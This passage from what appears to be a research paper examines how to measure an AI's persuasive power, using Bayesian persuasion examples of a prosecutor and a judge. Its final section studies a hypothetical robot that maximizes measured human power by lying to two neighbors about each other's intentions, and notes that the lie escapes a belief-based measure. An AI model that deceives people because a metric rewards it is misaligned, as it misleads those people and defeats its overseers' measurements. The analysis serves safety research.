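Oberman sets four conditions for a power measure in this setting. He argues that POWER fails the first two and that empowerment fails the fourth. The table shows how the four conditions apply to the persuasion gain for a single goal and to the belief term of a sender with no other means.

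| Condition | Gain for one goal | Belief term |
|---|---|---|
| It needs no distribution over goals | Yes | No |
| It measures steering, not luck | Partly | Yes |
| It is zero when messages have no effect and equals a direct agent's power under full compliance | Only with a change to the model | Only with a change to the model |
| It shows how much the person has lost | No | No |

The first condition addresses the criticism of averaging over goals. The gain for a single goal meets it, although calculating that gain still requires the judge's prior over guilt and innocence. For the second condition, the gain excludes what the sender would have received anyway, so a lucky starting point does not increase it. But the gain can also understate his control, as it did when the prior was 0.6. Averaging over goals corrects this, but doing so fails the first condition.

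Both versions of the belief term are zero when messages have no effect. Neither reaches the score of an agent who dictates verdicts, because a judge who follows Bayes' rule never complies fully with a sender who wants innocent people convicted. A modeler can extend both versions to a fully compliant judge by dropping obedience, the requirement that she find each recommendation worth following. The belief term then rises from 0.125 to 0.25, the same score as for dictating verdicts.

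The failure to meet the fourth condition is the most serious. The judge's accuracy is unchanged when the prosecutor gains 0.6, but it falls by nearly half when he gains 0.94 from nine copies of one report. His gain does not measure her loss, so her welfare has to be calculated separately.

### Facts nobody listed

In an online discussion, an economist asked AI alignment researchers whether Bayesian persuasion could help people learn from an AI that might also manipulate them. The economist was drawn to the result that an expert whose payoff is convex in the listener's belief reveals everything. One person replied that the AI might be able to stop its listener from updating by Bayes' rule. They also doubted that anyone could write a payoff over human beliefs that would produce good results in important cases without already knowing which beliefs people should have.

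Another reply was that the developers choose the AI's reward, so they could penalize it for withholding information. The harder task is to make it tell the truth, which the persuasion model assumes it does. The model also requires someone to list every possible state in advance. The list can be short, since a question about Apple's share price might need only facts such as how many iPhones the company sold. But the respondent expected listing every state to be practically impossible in most cases.

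The point about rewards is a convincing objection to using the model to train an AI. It matters less for measurement, which concerns what a sender could do if it wanted to. The need to list the states affects both uses, and a small change to the courtroom example shows how much can depend on that list.

Suppose the judge does not know whether the appeal court works. If it does, it soon frees any innocent person she convicts, and the mistake doesn't matter to her. If it doesn't, convicting an innocent person is twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one. She thinks the court is as likely to work as not, whether or not the defendant is guilty. On average the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, so without further information she still convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 0.5.

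| What the prosecutor can do | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| Choose what she learns about guilt | 60% |
| Choose what she learns about the appeal court | 64% |
| Choose what she learns about both | 80% |
| Make her stop caring about wrongful convictions | 100% |

The prosecutor reaches an 80 percent conviction rate by getting the judge to convict, out of every 100 defendants, all 30 who are guilty, the 35 innocent ones whom the appeal court would free, and 15 of the 35 innocent ones whom it would not. Those last 15 convictions are mistakes that count double, so they exactly balance the 30 correct ones. A modeler who listed only guilt and innocence would have put the prosecutor's limit at 60 percent.

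For a given goal, adding facts to the list cannot lower the persuasion value, because the AI can ignore them. An incomplete list therefore gives a lower bound, provided the receiver has a prior for the missing facts. If she has never thought of them, Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe when the AI brings them up. The bound can also be far too low if the AI knows many things that matter to people but are missing from the list.

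### Changing what someone wants

The last row of the table is outside the persuasion model, which holds the receiver's preferences fixed. If the prosecutor makes the judge indifferent to wrongful convictions, she convicts everyone without having learned anything, and his belief term includes none of those convictions. Political theorists have long treated shaping people's preferences as a separate kind of power. Oberman's supplement lists three kinds: getting people to do what they otherwise would not, keeping options off the agenda, and shaping what people want. Steven Lukes added the third in 1974, and a typical sign of it is that the people affected do not complain. Oberman's model covers the first two and leaves the third to future work.

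A modeler can sometimes treat a change in preferences as a change in belief. In the second row of the table, the judge cares less about wrongful convictions because she has heard good news about the appeal court. The limits of the theory then apply again, so the harm she expects from a wrongful conviction must average to its starting value. Good news in some cases therefore means bad news in others, and the prosecutor gets 64 percent instead of 100.

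This works only if she would accept that she had learned something, as with facts about appeals. It does not work if months of friendly conversation leave her caring less about strangers, because she started with no probabilities that those conversations could update. Treating this as a change in belief would impose a limit that nothing in her behavior supports. Moore and colleagues suspected this kind of change in their experiment on policy choices. A measure of AI influence therefore needs a separate test for changed preferences, such as asking people to make the same trade-offs before and after they talk to the system.

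### Unknown preferences and helpful advice

Even if the judge's preferences stay fixed, the prosecutor's power depends on whether he knows them. Suppose the judge is equally likely to require a belief in guilt of at least 0.5 or at least 0.9 before convicting. If the prosecutor knows which standard applies, he gets convictions for 60 percent of defendants under the first and 33 percent under the second, an average of 47 percent. If he doesn't know, his best plan is to aim for the stricter standard every time, which gets convictions for 33 percent. Anyone measuring his power has to separate their own uncertainty about the judge from the prosecutor's. An AI that has talked to someone for a year may know that person's standards much better than an outside evaluator does.

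Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by considering many goals a person might have rather than her actual goals. A belief term could likewise cover a range of possible receivers. It would then require a model of many people's behavior instead of knowledge of one person's preferences. Such a model is easier to estimate from data but could be wrong about the individual.

The belief term also counts helpful information as power. The reformer scores 0.3 for telling the judge the truth, and senders who want only correct verdicts account for 0.0375 of the 0.125 average. Excluding these senders would lower the average to 0.0875 but make it depend on judgments about which goals are good. Including them is more useful, because a truthful adviser has the same control over the judge as a dishonest one with the same access. Oberman handles the difference between these advisers with a separate credit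 for what an AI actually does for a person beyond what she could guarantee. Reporting the receiver's welfare next to the belief term would serve the same purpose.

### When an AI tries to increase human power

Some researchers would have AI systems pursue human power directly. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham suggested that this might be safer than having them maximize human utility. Their 2026 paper warns that such a system might still give people false beliefs about one another, for example in coordination problems, but they offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis.

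A small example shows how this could work under their formula. Two neighbors can each pay toward a footbridge, which needs both payments. Each has a 50 percent chance of wanting the bridge. A neighbor pays only if she wants it and thinks the other is at least 60 percent likely to pay. The robot does not know which neighbors want the bridge.

If both neighbors have accurate beliefs, neither pays, since the chance that the other even wants the bridge is only 50 percent. Each can be sure of having no bridge and has no chance of getting one, so each has $\log_2 1=0$ bits of individual power. Now the robot tells each of them that the other is 60 percent likely to pay. Anyone who wants the bridge then pays, and gets it half of the time. With the exponent that Heitzig and Potham favor, her power is

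$$\log_2\!\big(1^2+(\tfrac12)^2\big)\approx 0.32\ \text{bits}.$$

The lie has made both neighbors more powerful by this measure. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase the total measured power. They suggest a penalty that depends on how far people's beliefs about others diverge from the robot's predictions. In this example, the neighbors believe the probability is 60 percent when it is 50, a divergence of only about 0.03 bits. If designers subtracted the penalty from each person's power, it would need a weight of about 11 to remove the incentive to lie.

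A much smaller penalty would be enough if the robot had an honest way to get the same result. It could collect pledges and take the money only if both neighbors pledged. Neither would then risk paying for nothing, and each would again have 0.32 bits. The robot would have no reason to prefer the pledges to the lie unless there was a penalty, but the penalty could be any size.

A belief term for Bayesian receivers would not detect the lie. The robot has no information about either neighbor's wishes, so it has nothing to reveal and scores zero. Neighbors who knew that it always says "60 percent" would ignore it. Measuring this kind of influence would require assuming that people believe what the robot tells them, and an evaluator would need evidence of how often they do.
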